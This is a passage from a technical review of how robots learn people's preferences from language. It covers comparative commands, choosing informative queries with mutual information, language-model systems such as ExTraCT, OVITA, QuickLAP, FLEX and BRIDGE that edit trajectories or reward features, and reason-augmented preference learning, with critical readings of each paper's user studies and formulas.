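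Participants also marked whether they found each method satisfactory in three respects. They could mark both methods or neither.

| Satisfactory for | Commands | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Comparisons did better only on convenience. Choosing between two trajectories takes one click or key press, and the person doesn't have to work out what is wrong with either. People may accept a slower method if each answer takes less effort.

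### How far ten people's answers go

The same ten people judged both methods, so a sign test can show which of these differences could easily be due to chance. The test counts only the people who approved of one method and not the other. Its p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if each of them were equally likely to favour either method. The table doesn't show how many people approved of both, but its totals allow only a few possibilities. For time efficiency, the p-value must be about 0.01 or 0.02, which is good evidence that people found commands faster. For adaptability it lies between 0.06 and 0.18, so the advantage is plausible but uncertain. For convenience it is at least 0.5, so ratings from these ten people can't establish which method is more convenient.

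With commands, the average trajectory rating unexpectedly fell between the fifth query and the tenth. Yang and colleagues suggest that the rating after five queries may have been too high by chance, since it varied widely among participants, and that people may have been more lenient early on. After five queries with commands, they had watched only five trajectories, half as many as with comparisons, so they had less to compare the robot's choice with.

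If leniency is the explanation, it also affects the comparison between the methods, because it would raise the first rating for commands more than for comparisons. That would make the area under the curve larger for commands for a reason unrelated to learning. It would affect the final ratings less, because by then everyone had seen many of the 32 trajectories. Alternatively, the robot's choice may really have become worse for a while. A network trained on five commands can pick a good trajectory by luck, then pick a worse one when the next five commands change the scores. Showing participants the earlier choice again after the tenth query would help tell these explanations apart.

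Commands still had an advantage despite the balanced order. All ten people had first taken part in the trajectory improvement study, so they began the second study with practice in giving this robot commands but none in comparing its trajectories. The journal version acknowledges that the first study may have influenced the second.

According to the journal version, the participants were 24 years old on average and rated their experience with machine learning at 4.1 out of 5, so they were not typical household users either. People who know how such systems work may find it easier to choose commands the robot can use.

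Another limitation is that the instructions asked everyone for a successful grasp that avoided the pan, so participants had much the same goals on two of the three features. A robot that always chose a successful trajectory well clear of the pan, without learning from anyone, might also have received good ratings. The study did not test such a robot, so it shows that commands worked better than comparisons but not how much of either method's success came from learning individual preferences.

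The instructions also gave an example command for each of the three features: "move faster", "avoid the pan better" and "be more adept at picking up the spoon". This made the assumption behind the implicit loss more realistic, because participants had at least read about the alternatives. But as in the first study, the examples gave them little reason to use unfamiliar wording or ask about other features.

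A stronger test of personal preferences would give participants different goals. Half could want the arm to pass close to the pan, for example to scrape food into it, and half could want it to stay away. The same encoders should then lead to opposite choices for the two groups, and a robot that had learned only what most people want would fail for half of the participants.

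## 2025: Choosing which trajectory to show next

If a robot shows a person randomly chosen trajectories, some of the feedback it gets will be uninformative. When the arm passes right beside the cup, almost anyone will say "farther from the cup", so the robot learns little about what this particular person wants. Hirota and colleagues (*International Journal of Robotics Research*, November 2025) have the robot estimate, before each query, how much it would learn about the person's reward function from their command about each candidate trajectory. It then shows the candidate with the highest estimate. The encoders and reward losses are the same as in Yang and colleagues' method.

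### Two kinds of uncertainty

The estimate is the mutual information between the command and the reward function, which is the average amount by which hearing the command reduces the robot's uncertainty about the reward. Entropy measures uncertainty. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, their entropy is the sum of p · log₂(1/p). It is 0 bits when one outcome is certain, 1 bit for a fair coin and 2 bits for four equally likely outcomes. Mutual information can then take the form of a difference:

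mutual information = H(command) − average over possible users of H(command, given the user)

H is entropy. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's reward function, so it measures how undecided the person is.

Bıyık and colleagues use the same difference to score preference comparisons. They proved that an older rule called volume removal, which lacks the second term, gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical trajectories. Commands can also be hard to predict but uninformative, for example when a person sees a nearly perfect trajectory and comments on whatever comes to mind.

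### From two answers to any sentence

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) explains why it helps to compare the entropies of answers. The direct way to compute mutual information is to update the robot's beliefs for every possible answer to every possible question. With the 32 candidates and 496 sentences from the kitchen scene, that would take 15,872 updates before each query. Computing it as a difference between answer entropies requires only the current beliefs.

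But this shortcut works best when there are few possible answers. A comparison has two, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of each, so the computer can calculate both entropies exactly. A command can be any sentence, so there is no complete list to sum over, and there is no standard rule for how probable each sentence is. Hirota and colleagues sample command embeddings because they can't list every sentence, and they introduce a model of how people respond to provide the probabilities.

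Differences in how people word a request matter little if they don't depend on people's preferences. If people choose at random among five phrasings of every request, whatever their preferences, this adds log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, to both entropies, and it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The robot therefore only needs to predict the direction of the request, as long as the encoder gives paraphrases similar vectors.

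### Predicting what a person will say

In the response model, a command is more probable the better it aligns with the difference between the person's ideal trajectory and the one on show. If φ is the embedding of the trajectory shown, φ* that of the ideal one and ψ that of the command, then

P(ψ) = ψ · (φ* − φ) / Σ ψ′ · (φ* − φ)

where the sum runs over all the sampled commands ψ′.

The formula requires φ* for every user the robot considers possible, and finding each one could take a separate search. Hirota and colleagues avoid these searches by making two assumptions. First, they assume the reward is linear in the trajectory embedding φ, so it equals v · φ for some weights v, plus a possible constant. Second, they assume v and φ both have a length of about 1. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when the vectors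 are equal. The ideal trajectory's embedding is therefore v, so the robot can use v in place of φ*.

In this model, the choice of trajectory also affects how informative the user's command is. With a linear reward, φ cancels out of the reward losses. Here it stays in the formula, so "faster" is stronger evidence that the user prefers speed when the trajectory was already fast.

As written, the formula doesn't always give probabilities. A command that points away from the ideal has a negative dot product, and if every command in the list has an exact opposite, the denominator is zero. A programmer could set negative values to zero or raise e to the power of each dot product, as the synthetic human does with its gains.

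The unit-length assumption also leads to wrong predictions for people who don't care about a feature. In the invented space of speed and distance from the cup, a person who cares only about speed has v = (1, 0), so the model places their ideal at a middling distance from the cup. If the robot shows them a trajectory at (0.6, 0.8), the difference is (0.4, −0.8). With negative values set to zero, the model predicts that they will say "closer to the cup" two thirds of the time. The synthetic human avoids this problem because it multiplies each gap by the person's weight on that feature. Training doesn't guarantee unit length either, since the norm penalty allows shorter trajectory embeddings.

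### Two trajectories and two users

Suppose the robot has narrowed the possibilities to two equally likely users. Both want the arm to stay well away from the cup, but one wants it to move fast, with weights (0.6, 0.8), and the other wants it to move slowly, with weights (−0.6, 0.8). The robot can show one of two medium-speed trajectories, one that passes close to the cup, at (0, −1), or one that stays far away, at (0, 1). The four possible commands are "faster" (1, 0), "slower" (−1, 0), "farther" (0, 1) and "closer" (0, −1). Negative values count as zero.

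For the close trajectory, the fast user's difference is (0.6, 1.8). That user says "farther" with probability 1.8 / 2.4 = 75% and "faster" with probability 25%. The other values are calculated the same way.

| | Close trajectory | Distant trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Fast user | "Farther" 75%, "faster" 25% | "Faster" 75%, "closer" 25% |
| Slow user | "Farther" 75%, "slower" 25% | "Slower" 75%, "closer" 25% |
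| Robot's uncertainty | 1.06 bits | 1.56 bits |
| User's own uncertainty | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.25 bits | 0.75 bits |

The robot should show the distant trajectory. The close one prompts both users to complain about the cup, so the robot learns nothing about speed. Using exponentials instead of setting negative values to zero lowers the two results to 0.06 and 0.12 bits, but the distant trajectory is still the better choice.

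A robot that aimed only to please the person would also choose the distant trajectory, since it gives both users a higher reward. A good trajectory can be informative because it removes the complaints that everyone shares. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) also assumes that a correction depends on both the person's ideal trajectory and the one shown, but its robot always shows its current best trajectory. This spares people from watching bad but informative motions, but the robot may not show a trajectory that would have settled an important doubt.

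### From a belief to the next query

The full procedure repeats these steps:

1. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the weights of a linear reward and updates it after each command.
2. It simplifies the result with a Laplace approximation, which replaces a complicated distribution with a Gaussian (a bell curve in several dimensions) centred on its peak and matched to its curvature there.
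3. It draws sample weights from the Gaussian. Each sample represents a possible user.
4. It uses the response model and another Laplace approximation to draw command embeddings that these users might give.
5. It estimates the mutual information for each candidate trajectory and shows the highest-scoring one.

Hirota and colleagues use the linear reward only to choose queries. The final reward function is a neural network, which they train on the commands, as in the method with random queries.

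A single Gaussian describes some beliefs poorly. In the example, the robot's belief has two separate peaks, one for a fast user and one for a slow user. A Gaussian centred on one peak may give little probability to the other, and the robot would then underestimate how much it could learn from a question about speed.

To estimate mutual information from samples, the program should draw a command for each sampled user and compute log₂ of the ratio between the command's probability for that user and its average probability over all users. In the example, "faster" about the distant trajectory has a probability of 75% for the fast user and 37.5% on average, so it gives 1 bit. "Closer" is equally probable for both users and gives 0 bits. But the simplified formula that Hirota and colleagues print adds up the logarithms for all combinations of sampled commands and sampled users, without weighting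 them. If a programmer paired every command with every user, this sum would be largest when all users were equally likely to give each command, so the robot would choose the least informative trajectory. Bıyık and colleagues' formula for comparisons avoids this by weighting each term by the probability of the answer.

Computing time is another concern. Bıyık notes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that information-gain methods must solve an optimization problem for every query, and describes choosing several queries at once as a faster alternative for comparisons. With a few dozen recorded candidates, the robot can simply score them all.

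Bıyık and colleagues also worked out when a robot should stop asking questions. The robot subtracts a penalty, such as one for the person's time, from the information each question offers, and stops when the result is negative for every question. This rule would also work for commands, since it requires only an estimate of mutual information.

### Active and random queries in simulation

Hirota and colleagues tested the procedure in Robosuite and Meta-World against random queries and three other active methods:

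| Method | How it chooses a trajectory | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | A neural network |
| Hirota and colleagues' method | Mutual information, with sampled linear rewards | A neural network |
| Purely Bayesian | Same as above | The average of the sampled linear weights |
| BALD | Mutual information, with several networks as possible users | The average of the networks |
| Query by committee | Largest disagreement among several networks' scores | Several networks |

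BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) is Houlsby and colleagues' name for the difference of entropies. In this experiment, it therefore has the same objective as Hirota and colleagues' method but represents uncertainty differently. Query by committee doesn't consider what the person might say. Disagreement among its networks can also be misleading, because the reward losses depend only on differences in score, so one network can score every trajectory higher than another does and still agree with it about every preference.

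Active selection clearly beat random queries in both environments. The learned reward predicted the synthetic humans' preferences better after the same number of commands, and the robot found high-reward trajectories sooner. Active selection also beat preference comparisons, but the pairs in those comparisons were random. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of this advantage would remain against the active version of preference comparisons, which has existed since 2019.

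The differences among the active methods were smaller. Hirota and colleagues' method had the best cross-entropy in both environments, which measures how well the learned reward predicts preferences. It improved the true reward of the robot's chosen trajectory slightly faster in Meta-World and tied in Robosuite. Each environment had only a few synthetic humans, so small gaps between the curves don't establish a ranking.

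This pattern makes sense given what mutual information measures. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) points out that reducing uncertainty about the reward weights may be the wrong objective if the robot has a different goal. Suppose two possible users would both like the same recorded trajectory best. Telling them apart improves predictions about other pairs of trajectories, which improves the cross-entropy, but it doesn't change what the robot should do.

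The purely Bayesian learner did worse in both environments, and its results jumped from one query to the next. Since it chooses queries by the same rule as Hirota and colleagues' method, this difference comes from the final reward model. Hirota and colleagues attribute the jumps to drawing new weights after every command. Using the mean of the Gaussian instead of averaging random draws would remove this noise, though a linear reward might still fit less well than a neural network.

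They also suspect that the networks in the two ensemble methods were too alike to disagree usefully, because the synthetic humans had such simple rewards. If so, BALD and query by committee might do better with real people, whose preferences are more complicated.

### A third user study

Hirota and colleagues then compared active and random queries on the real arm in the kitchen scene, with a different group of ten people. Subjective scores averaged 8.31% higher with active queries, about a third of the 23.9% advantage that commands had over comparisons in the earlier study.

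If random queries had averaged 3.5 on a five-point scale, active queries would have averaged about 3.8. Ten people can't establish a difference that small unless they largely agree. Even if each person rated both methods, and the differences between their two ratings had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the average difference would be only about 1.5 standard errors above zero. The simulations are stronger evidence that active selection speeds up learning, while the user study suggests that people may notice a modest benefit.

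The small set of 32 candidates may also have limited the advantage of active selection. If eight of them were highly informative, a robot showing five at random would include at least one of those eight 79% of the time. Active selection should matter more with thousands of candidates, most of them uninformative. But a larger set wouldn't help with a feature that the encoders don't record, such as the tilt of the spoon.

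### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

Mutual information depends on the robot's current beliefs, so a robot that is confident and wrong may not ask the question that would correct it. Merker, Walker and Bobu studied this problem in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), where the robot learned from demonstrations before asking for preference comparisons. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to a person. The robot can then learn a misleading weight for distance from the person and waste its first questions correcting it.

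Their method identifies the neglected features from the demonstrations and makes the robot's beliefs about them uninformative before choosing any questions. It keeps what the robot learned from the demonstrations about the other relevant features. In simulation, this beat the standard active method by 13.0% on average after five comparisons, and by up to 30.8%.

Even the fine-tuned encoders sometimes get a command's direction wrong, and the response model doesn't account for these errors. If the encoder misreads a request about speed, the robot may become confident about the wrong preference and avoid showing the trajectories that would expose the mistake, whereas random queries would eventually include some of them.

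Merker and colleagues also had the robot tell people which feature it was unsure about. In a study with 12 participants, these explanations significantly improved the learned reward and made the questions easier to answer. But participants didn't clearly prefer them, and some wanted to balance the features themselves. In simulation, adding explanations to the standard method made learning level off at a lower reward, because the answers no longer showed how the person traded the named feature against the others.

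To use the same idea, robots would have to learn from commands differently. The implicit loss assumes that people ask for the change they value most. If the robot has just asked for a comment on its speed, "faster" shows that the person wants more speed, but not that they care more about speed than about distance from the cup. The learner should then compare the command only with other requests about speed.

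## 2024–2026: Language models that edit trajectories through code and named features

Adding a property such as the tilt of a spoon to a shared latent space requires collecting new examples and retraining the encoders. Several systems built since 2024 avoid this by using a pretrained language model to translate the command into human-readable text, such as a feature name or a few lines of Python. Ordinary software then uses this text to change the trajectory or the reward function.

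### Matching a command to a written description

*ExTraCT*, which first appeared in January 2024, describes the simplest of these systems. An object detector supplies the name and position of each object on the table. The program then fills in eight templates to list the changes it can make: closer to an object, farther from an object, up, down, left, right, forward and backward. For a cup, a bowl and a spoon, it lists twelve changes, two for each object and one for each of the six directions.

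Each change comes with a few phrases, such as "Stay away from the cup" and "Increase distance to the cup". A sentence encoder called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeds these phrases and the user's command. The program picks the change whose best phrase has the highest cosine similarity to the command. If that similarity is below 0.6, the system can warn the user instead of moving. The developers preferred a small encoder to a model like GPT-4 because the encoder runs on ordinary hardware without an internet connection.

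A hand-written rule then bends the path:

new path = old path + w · F

F is a force on each waypoint, and w sets the size of the change. For "higher", the force lifts every waypoint. For "stay away from the cup", it pushes only the waypoints within 0.3 of the cup. A final step adjusts the path so the robot's joints can follow it.

The rule works for any arrangement of objects, so nobody has to generate training scenes, but it is crude. The developers kept w at 1 in all their experiments, so "a bit farther" and "a lot farther" had the same effect. Read literally, the rule also does nothing for "move closer to the cup" if the whole path is more than 0.3 away from the cup.

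### ExTraCT against LaTTe

ExTraCT's developers ran both systems in the re-test in which LaTTe scored near chance on distance to an object. The re-test used 65,261 examples from LaTTe's dataset and excluded commands about speed, which ExTraCT's templates didn't cover.

| Correct direction | ExTraCT | LaTTe |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to an object | 86.1% | 53.5% |
| Fixed direction, such as "go left" | 92.3% | 92.6% |
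| All commands | 89.2% | 73.4% |

ExTraCT's whole advantage comes from commands about objects. For these, the test checks whether the waypoint nearest the object has moved closer or farther away, and the hand-written rule makes almost exactly that change once the program has found the right phrase.

All of ExTraCT's errors in this test came from matching the wrong phrase, such as matching "Go to the upper part" to "Go to the bottom". "Stay further away from the Egyptian cat" had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with "Stay closer to the Egyptian cat", but only 0.90 with "Walk a lot further away from the Egyptian cat". ExTraCT uses these similarities as the evidence for its explanation of LaTTe's failures, although they come from a sentence encoder like its own rather than from LaTTe's BERT.

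These numbers also show a weakness in the warning system. A threshold of 0.6 catches commands that resemble none of the phrases, but a command can easily score above 0.6 when matched with its opposite. The arm could then move toward the object the user wants it to avoid, without any warning.

In a simulated study, 15 people judged ExTraCT and LaTTe on five commands in each of three scenes. ExTraCT changed the path correctly for 88% of the 225 commands and LaTTe for 56%, and people preferred ExTraCT's result 86% of the time. But the developers had written three of the five commands in each scene, so only 90 came from the participants. ExTraCT failed on 27 commands. Twelve needed a change the templates didn't cover, such as "Move below the fridge", ten combined two changes, and ExTraCT matched the other five to the wrong phrase. If all 27 failures were on the participants' own commands, its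 success rate on those commands was 70%.

The developers could see which phrase had caused each matching error, so they added four phrases to the templates, including "Move towards" and "Stay further away from". This eliminated the mismatches when they retested on the sentences that had supplied the new phrases. The result shows that matching errors are easy to fix after they happen, but not that the system will understand the next unfamiliar phrase.

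New features are also fairly easy to add. For a robot that feeds people, the developers defined bite size and feeding speed, wrote phrases for each, and connected bite size to a scooping motion that the program could scale up or down. When told "Feed me bigger bites", the robot took a larger scoop. Adding these features required no retraining, but someone had to anticipate that users would care about bite size and write a rule for changing it.

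### Letting the language model write the rule

A large language model can write such a rule after receiving the command. Maurya, Ghosh and Prakash tried this with GPT-4o in *Trajectory Adaptation Using Large Language Models* (April 2025). They criticize LaTTe for needing training and being biased toward a limited set of simple edits. Their example commands include exact amounts and conditions, such as "Go left by 20" and "Stop when you reach near the box".

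The prompt describes the coordinate system and two available functions, one that returns the waypoints with their speeds and one that returns an object's position. It also contains an instruction to make gradual changes and two example plans. GPT-4o returns a plan in words together with Python code that carries it out. The user reads the plan and can correct it before the code runs.

The April paper's only evidence for this approach is example plots from simulated robots, which don't show how often the method works. Maurya and colleagues also removed commands such as "Top" and "Upper part" from the LaTTe examples because they considered them too uninformative for a pretrained model. LaTTe could learn what "top" usually meant from its training data, whereas GPT-4o had only the prompt. The criticism that training biases a model toward certain edits is fair, but that bias can help when users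 give fragmentary commands.

In August 2025, the group published a fuller system, OVITA. Maurya and colleagues print its code for the command "Move closer to the cassette while maintaining a constant speed throughout". The code does three things:

1. It looks up the position of the cassette.
2. It moves every waypoint 10% of the way toward it.
3. It sets the speed at every waypoint to 1.0.

The command didn't give either number, so the language model had to choose both. With LaTTe, the corresponding choices are hidden in the network's weights. OVITA shows the user the main parameters, and a second call to a language model explains the code to people who don't program. The user can then reply that 10% is too little. Someone who reads the code carefully could also notice that it moves the start and the goal, which would be a mistake if the arm had to put a bottle down in a particular place.

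Code can also make changes that a list of features is unlikely to include. When told to "create a spiral in the middle of the trajectory", OVITA kept the first half of the path, added waypoints for the spiral and then followed the rest of the original path. It could also raise most of the path while lowering its end point. ExTraCT has no template for either request, and Yang and colleagues' robot could make such a motion only if someone had already recorded it.

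Comparative commands can be ambiguous in follow-up comments. After one change, "a bit lower" could mean lower than the original path or the modified one. In OVITA, the user selects which path the comment refers to.

### Keeping the generated path smooth and safe

The April method could produce jerky paths. OVITA therefore passes the path from the code to an optimizer, which minimizes

a · ‖x − x_ref‖² + b · ‖Dx‖²

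Here x_ref is the path from the code, x is the final path and Dx lists the differences between consecutive waypoints. The first term keeps x close to x_ref, and the second discourages sudden jumps. The optimizer also enforces a maximum speed, workspace limits and a safety margin around obstacles. It can hold the start and goal fixed, which would correct that part of the cassette code.

This type of problem, a convex quadratic program, is quick to solve, but its limits have to be linear. "Stay at least 10 cm from the centre of the cup" isn't linear, since the path could go around either side. OVITA replaces this limit with a linear approximation at each waypoint of the code's path. If the required distance is r and the waypoint is only d from the centre, the approximation forces it outward by at least

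(r² − d²) / (2d)

With r = 10 cm, a waypoint 9 cm from the centre has to move 1.1 cm, which is about right. At 5 cm it has to move 7.5 cm, although 5 cm would be enough. At 1 cm it has to move almost 50 cm, and for a waypoint exactly at the centre there is no solution.

Maurya and colleagues argue that the approximation is accurate because the final path stays near the one the code produces. That holds only if the code's path is already nearly safe. The optimizer can fix a path that clips the edge of the cup, but if the path goes through the middle, it may add a large detour or fail to find a solution. Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that the solver can fail when constraints are too strict or conflict with each other.

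### How people rated OVITA

Maurya and colleagues tested OVITA on 230 trajectories. Of these, 75 came from LaTTe's dataset, 75 had more complex commands and 80 came from simulated and real robots. They tested each trajectory with three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 30 people carried out the 690 evaluations. One participant could refine the new trajectory with further comments. A different participant then rated it from 1 to 5, so that nobody judged the result of their own corrections.

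OVITA succeeded in 81.4% of cases on average, where success meant a rating of 4 or 5. Raters gave the explanations of the code an average of 4.1 out of 5. The code ran in 92.9% of cases. If every trajectory whose code didn't run counted as a failure, programming errors such as wrong function names or division by zero would explain about 38% of failures. Maurya and colleagues warn that the models may misinterpret vague terms such as "very" and "relatively slower".

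OVITA got significantly better ratings than LaTTe and ExTraCT on both simple and complex commands. However, Maurya and colleagues ran ExTraCT with w between 0.1 and 0.5, so its changes were at most half as large as in its developers' tests. Some raters may have marked ExTraCT down for moving in the right direction but not far enough.

ExTraCT did worse than LaTTe on the complex commands, reversing the earlier result. ExTraCT has to choose a single change from its list, while LaTTe's network may sometimes carry out part of a longer request. An explicit list of features is therefore reliable only for commands it was designed to cover.

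OVITA's flexibility makes it slower. It took 12.3 seconds on average to respond, compared with 3.2 for LaTTe and 0.4 for ExTraCT. That delay is acceptable when a person is planning the next attempt, but too long when an arm is already moving toward a glass.

### Combining words with a push

Code that edits waypoints changes one trajectory but doesn't update the robot's estimate of the person's preferences. Two other systems use the language model to change a reward function instead. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a spoken command with a physical correction, such as turning the steering wheel of a partly automated car. Its reward is linear in features that engineers choose in advance.

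Suppose the driver steers away from a traffic cone and says "stay away from the cones". The turn raises the cone-distance feature by 0.4 but lowers the lane-alignment feature by 0.3. A system that learns only from the turn will put more weight on distance from cones but also less on staying in lane, as if the driver disliked staying in lane.

QuickLAP makes two calls to GPT-4o to separate the intended change from the side effect. The first marks each feature as relevant or irrelevant. The second estimates how much each weight should change, μ, and how confident it is, from 0 to 1. Both prompts include the changes that the physical correction caused, so the model can work out what a vague phrase like "watch out for that thing" refers to. For each feature, the new weight is

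new weight = old weight + (s · Δ + μ) / (p · s + 1)

Δ is the change that the turn caused in the feature, s is small when the language model is confident, and p is very large for irrelevant features. With typical settings, an irrelevant feature such as lane alignment keeps its old weight. If μ is 2 for the cones and the model's confidence is 0.9, their weight rises by about 1.98, almost entirely because of the words. At a confidence of 0.5, it rises by about 1.2, based on an even mix of the words and the turn.

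QuickLAP also caps μ at five times the size of Δ. This prevents wild guesses, but it also prevents words from changing the weight of a feature that the physical correction left untouched. A driver who steers away from a cone and adds "and go slower" will change the weight on speed only if the correction also affected the car's speed.

Abi Nader and colleagues say that QuickLAP cuts the error in the learned weights by over 70% against its baselines. In simulation, the reduction relative to physical corrections alone varied widely:

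| Scenario | Physical corrections only | QuickLAP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, cone | 0.692 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.450 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Four lanes, several of each | 0.319 | 0.206 | 35% |
| Robot arm avoiding a block | 0.102 | 0.044 | 56% |

The headline figure applies only to the two simplest roads. Across all four, the average error fell by 59%. Even vague language helped. The average error was 0.51 without any words, 0.28 with "Be careful" and 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone".

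In simulation, a version that used the physical correction only in the prompt, and not in the formula, did about as well as the full system. In a study with 15 real drivers, the commands were less precise, and some drivers gave commands such as "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any one feature. In that study, the full system had significantly lower error than both the version that relied on language for its updates and physical corrections alone.

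### Adding, widening and removing features

QuickLAP can't learn about a feature that the engineers left out. FLEX, described in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026), has GPT-4o edit the list of features. Suppose a robot carries a full cup of coffee, and the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX can respond with three edits:

- Add a feature for distance to the laptop, with new code to compute it.
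- Generalize it to distance from all electronic devices, since a phone needs the same protection.
- Mask, or remove, an irrelevant feature such as distance to a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns the weights of the remaining features from demonstrations. The developers tested each combination of edits in a simple grid world and compared FLEX with ALGAE, an earlier method that only adds features. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst.

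| Edits needed | ALGAE (adds only) | FLEX |
|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generalize | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| Mask | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Add and generalize | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Add and mask | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Mask and generalize | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.99 |

The developers designed these cases to need particular edits, so the table doesn't show how often real users need them. It does show that adding features is not enough when users need those edits. GPT-4o was less reliable when asked for the whole new list at once, with scores from 0.64 to 0.99, so breaking the problem into three narrow questions helped, at least with this model.

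In separate trials, GPT-4o made the wrong edit in 8.6% of cases when adding, 5.7% when generalizing and 3.8% when masking. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one wrong edit. Since the scores are high, many such errors probably do little harm, or demonstrations compensate for them.

Twelve people also gave FLEX five corrections in a row on a simulated arm. They rated it significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance and understanding their intent. But the researchers told them which preferences to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and these agreed with common sense. The developers acknowledge that FLEX fails when preferences are personal or counterintuitive. Generalizing is riskier in those cases because someone who wants the robot to avoid one particular laptop may not mind if it passes close to an old calculator.

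Masking has a similar weakness to the implicit loss in Yang and colleagues' method, because it can treat a user's silence about a feature as evidence that the feature matters less to them. A user who mentions only the laptop may also care about the bowl. Including earlier corrections in the prompt reduces this risk, but it can't protect a preference that the user has never stated.

FLEX uses language only to decide which features matter. If the user says "Stay even further away from the laptop" and the laptop is already on its list of features, FLEX ignores the request for a larger distance. It has to learn from demonstrations how much the distance matters, so it can't fully use one of the most common comparative commands.

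### "More gently"

These systems handle new wording and some new features without retraining, whereas Yang and colleagues' shared space is limited to objects in its training data. But the program needs a quantity that it can compute or control. FLEX's code looks up the positions of all objects with a property such as "electronic", and in the experiments a hand-written description listed each object's properties. FLEX generalized from laptops to phones partly because both descriptions already contained the word "electronic". A robot in a real kitchen would need another system to recognize the objects, locate them and supply their properties.

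Writing features explicitly also makes them easier to correct, provided code can measure them. A sample function in FLEX's prompt counts only the moments when the gripper is within a set distance of the object. That fits "stay away from the laptop" better than the total distance over a trajectory, which Yang and colleagues used to label their training data. An engineer who notices the wrong measure can replace one line of code instead of retraining the encoders.

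"More gently" is harder to translate. For a robot carrying a bottle, it might mean a lower speed, smoother acceleration or a softer landing. For one wiping someone's arm, it probably means less pressure. OVITA's waypoints contain positions and speeds but no force, so its code can slow the wiping but can't reduce the pressure. The FLEX paper likewise says that dynamic tasks and soft objects may need information beyond language to specify the relevant features.

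A learned space could in principle avoid this problem. If people labelled enough pairs of motions as more or less gentle, a trajectory encoder could learn the difference without anyone defining it, provided its inputs included the right signals, such as force. Nobody has tested this with Yang and colleagues' method, whose training sentences avoided words like "gentle".

Newer models have since surpassed all the large language models used in these systems. A stronger model would probably write code that runs without errors more often and make fewer wrong edits. It might also identify more of the possible meanings of "gently". But it couldn't supply a force reading from a robot without a force sensor, or determine which meaning a user intended without clarification.

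BRIDGE, an assistive system by Wang and colleagues, has a force setting and can ask the user questions. Each waypoint has a position, a speed and a force, and GPT-4.1 translates a command into multipliers for these quantities. A change can also fade with distance from a part of the body. By default, "go slower near my wrist" halves the robot arm's speed at the wrist, while the arm moves at about 70% of its original speed 7 cm away and 93% at 14 cm. Because the language model returns only a few numbers instead of a program, the robot responds in 1.7 seconds on average.

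If a comment such as "This doesn't feel good" doesn't correspond to any of these quantities, BRIDGE asks the user to explain. It did so for 17% of the comments in a study with 18 people aged 74 to 90. Participants welcomed these questions, though some thought the robot didn't need to confirm every change it made.

The same study shows how hard it is to test whether a robot has become gentler. The robot scratched, fed and wiped participants, and in some trials it paused after each command but then continued as before. When participants had asked it to scratch a different spot, they noticed that it hadn't and rated those trials as failures. But when they had asked it to change the pressure of a washcloth, at least three quarters of the ratings for the unchanged motion were 5 or higher out of 7, not significantly different from the ratings for trials in which the force could change. Some participants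 said they had felt a change. High user ratings are therefore weak evidence that a robot has understood "more gently", and a convincing test would also have to measure the force.

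## 2026: Reasons as directions, and separate rewards for named qualities

Code and named features only work for properties that a program can measure. Two methods from 2026 instead learn properties from people's comparisons of trajectories, using language to identify the property behind each comparison. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (March 2026) describes ReCouPLe, which turns a person's reason for a preference into a direction in a shared space, much as Yang and colleagues do with commands. Freeform Preference Learning (FPL), from June 2026, uses a network that takes a trajectory and the name of a quality, such as "speed" or "carefulness", and returns a score for that quality without using such directions.

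Neither method takes comparative commands as input, but someone who prefers a trajectory "because it is faster" gives much the same information as someone who watches the slower trajectory and says "go faster".

### Large red boxes

A preference comparison doesn't show which property determined the choice. In the ReCouPLe paper's example, a person wants an arm to pick up a box big enough for toys. In every training pair, the arm picks up a large red box in one trajectory and a small blue box in the other, and the person prefers the first. A reward function that values red fits these preferences as well as one that values size, but it fails when the robot must choose between a large blue box and a small red one.

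Size and colour are confounded in this example, meaning they always vary together in the data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the same problem in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. A program trained on it can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied how this happens with preference comparisons. Irrelevant features, inconsistent answers and missing information about the scene all made the learned reward worse. A robot that optimizes a wrong reward also tends to move into situations unlike the training data, where the predicted reward is high but the true reward is low.

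A person could remove the ambiguity by adding "because the box is larger". *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) already used comparisons of individual features, but an engineer had to design the features first. ReCouPLe takes the reason as a sentence and needs no list of features.

### Splitting a trajectory along a reason

ReCouPLe uses T5 to turn the task description, such as "pick up larger cube to target sphere", into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. T5 stays frozen, so training changes only the trajectory encoder, which produces φ. The reward is the dot product φ · θ.

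During training, ReCouPLe splits φ into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The dot products of the two parts with θ are r∥, the reward that the reason explains, and r⊥, the rest of the full reward.

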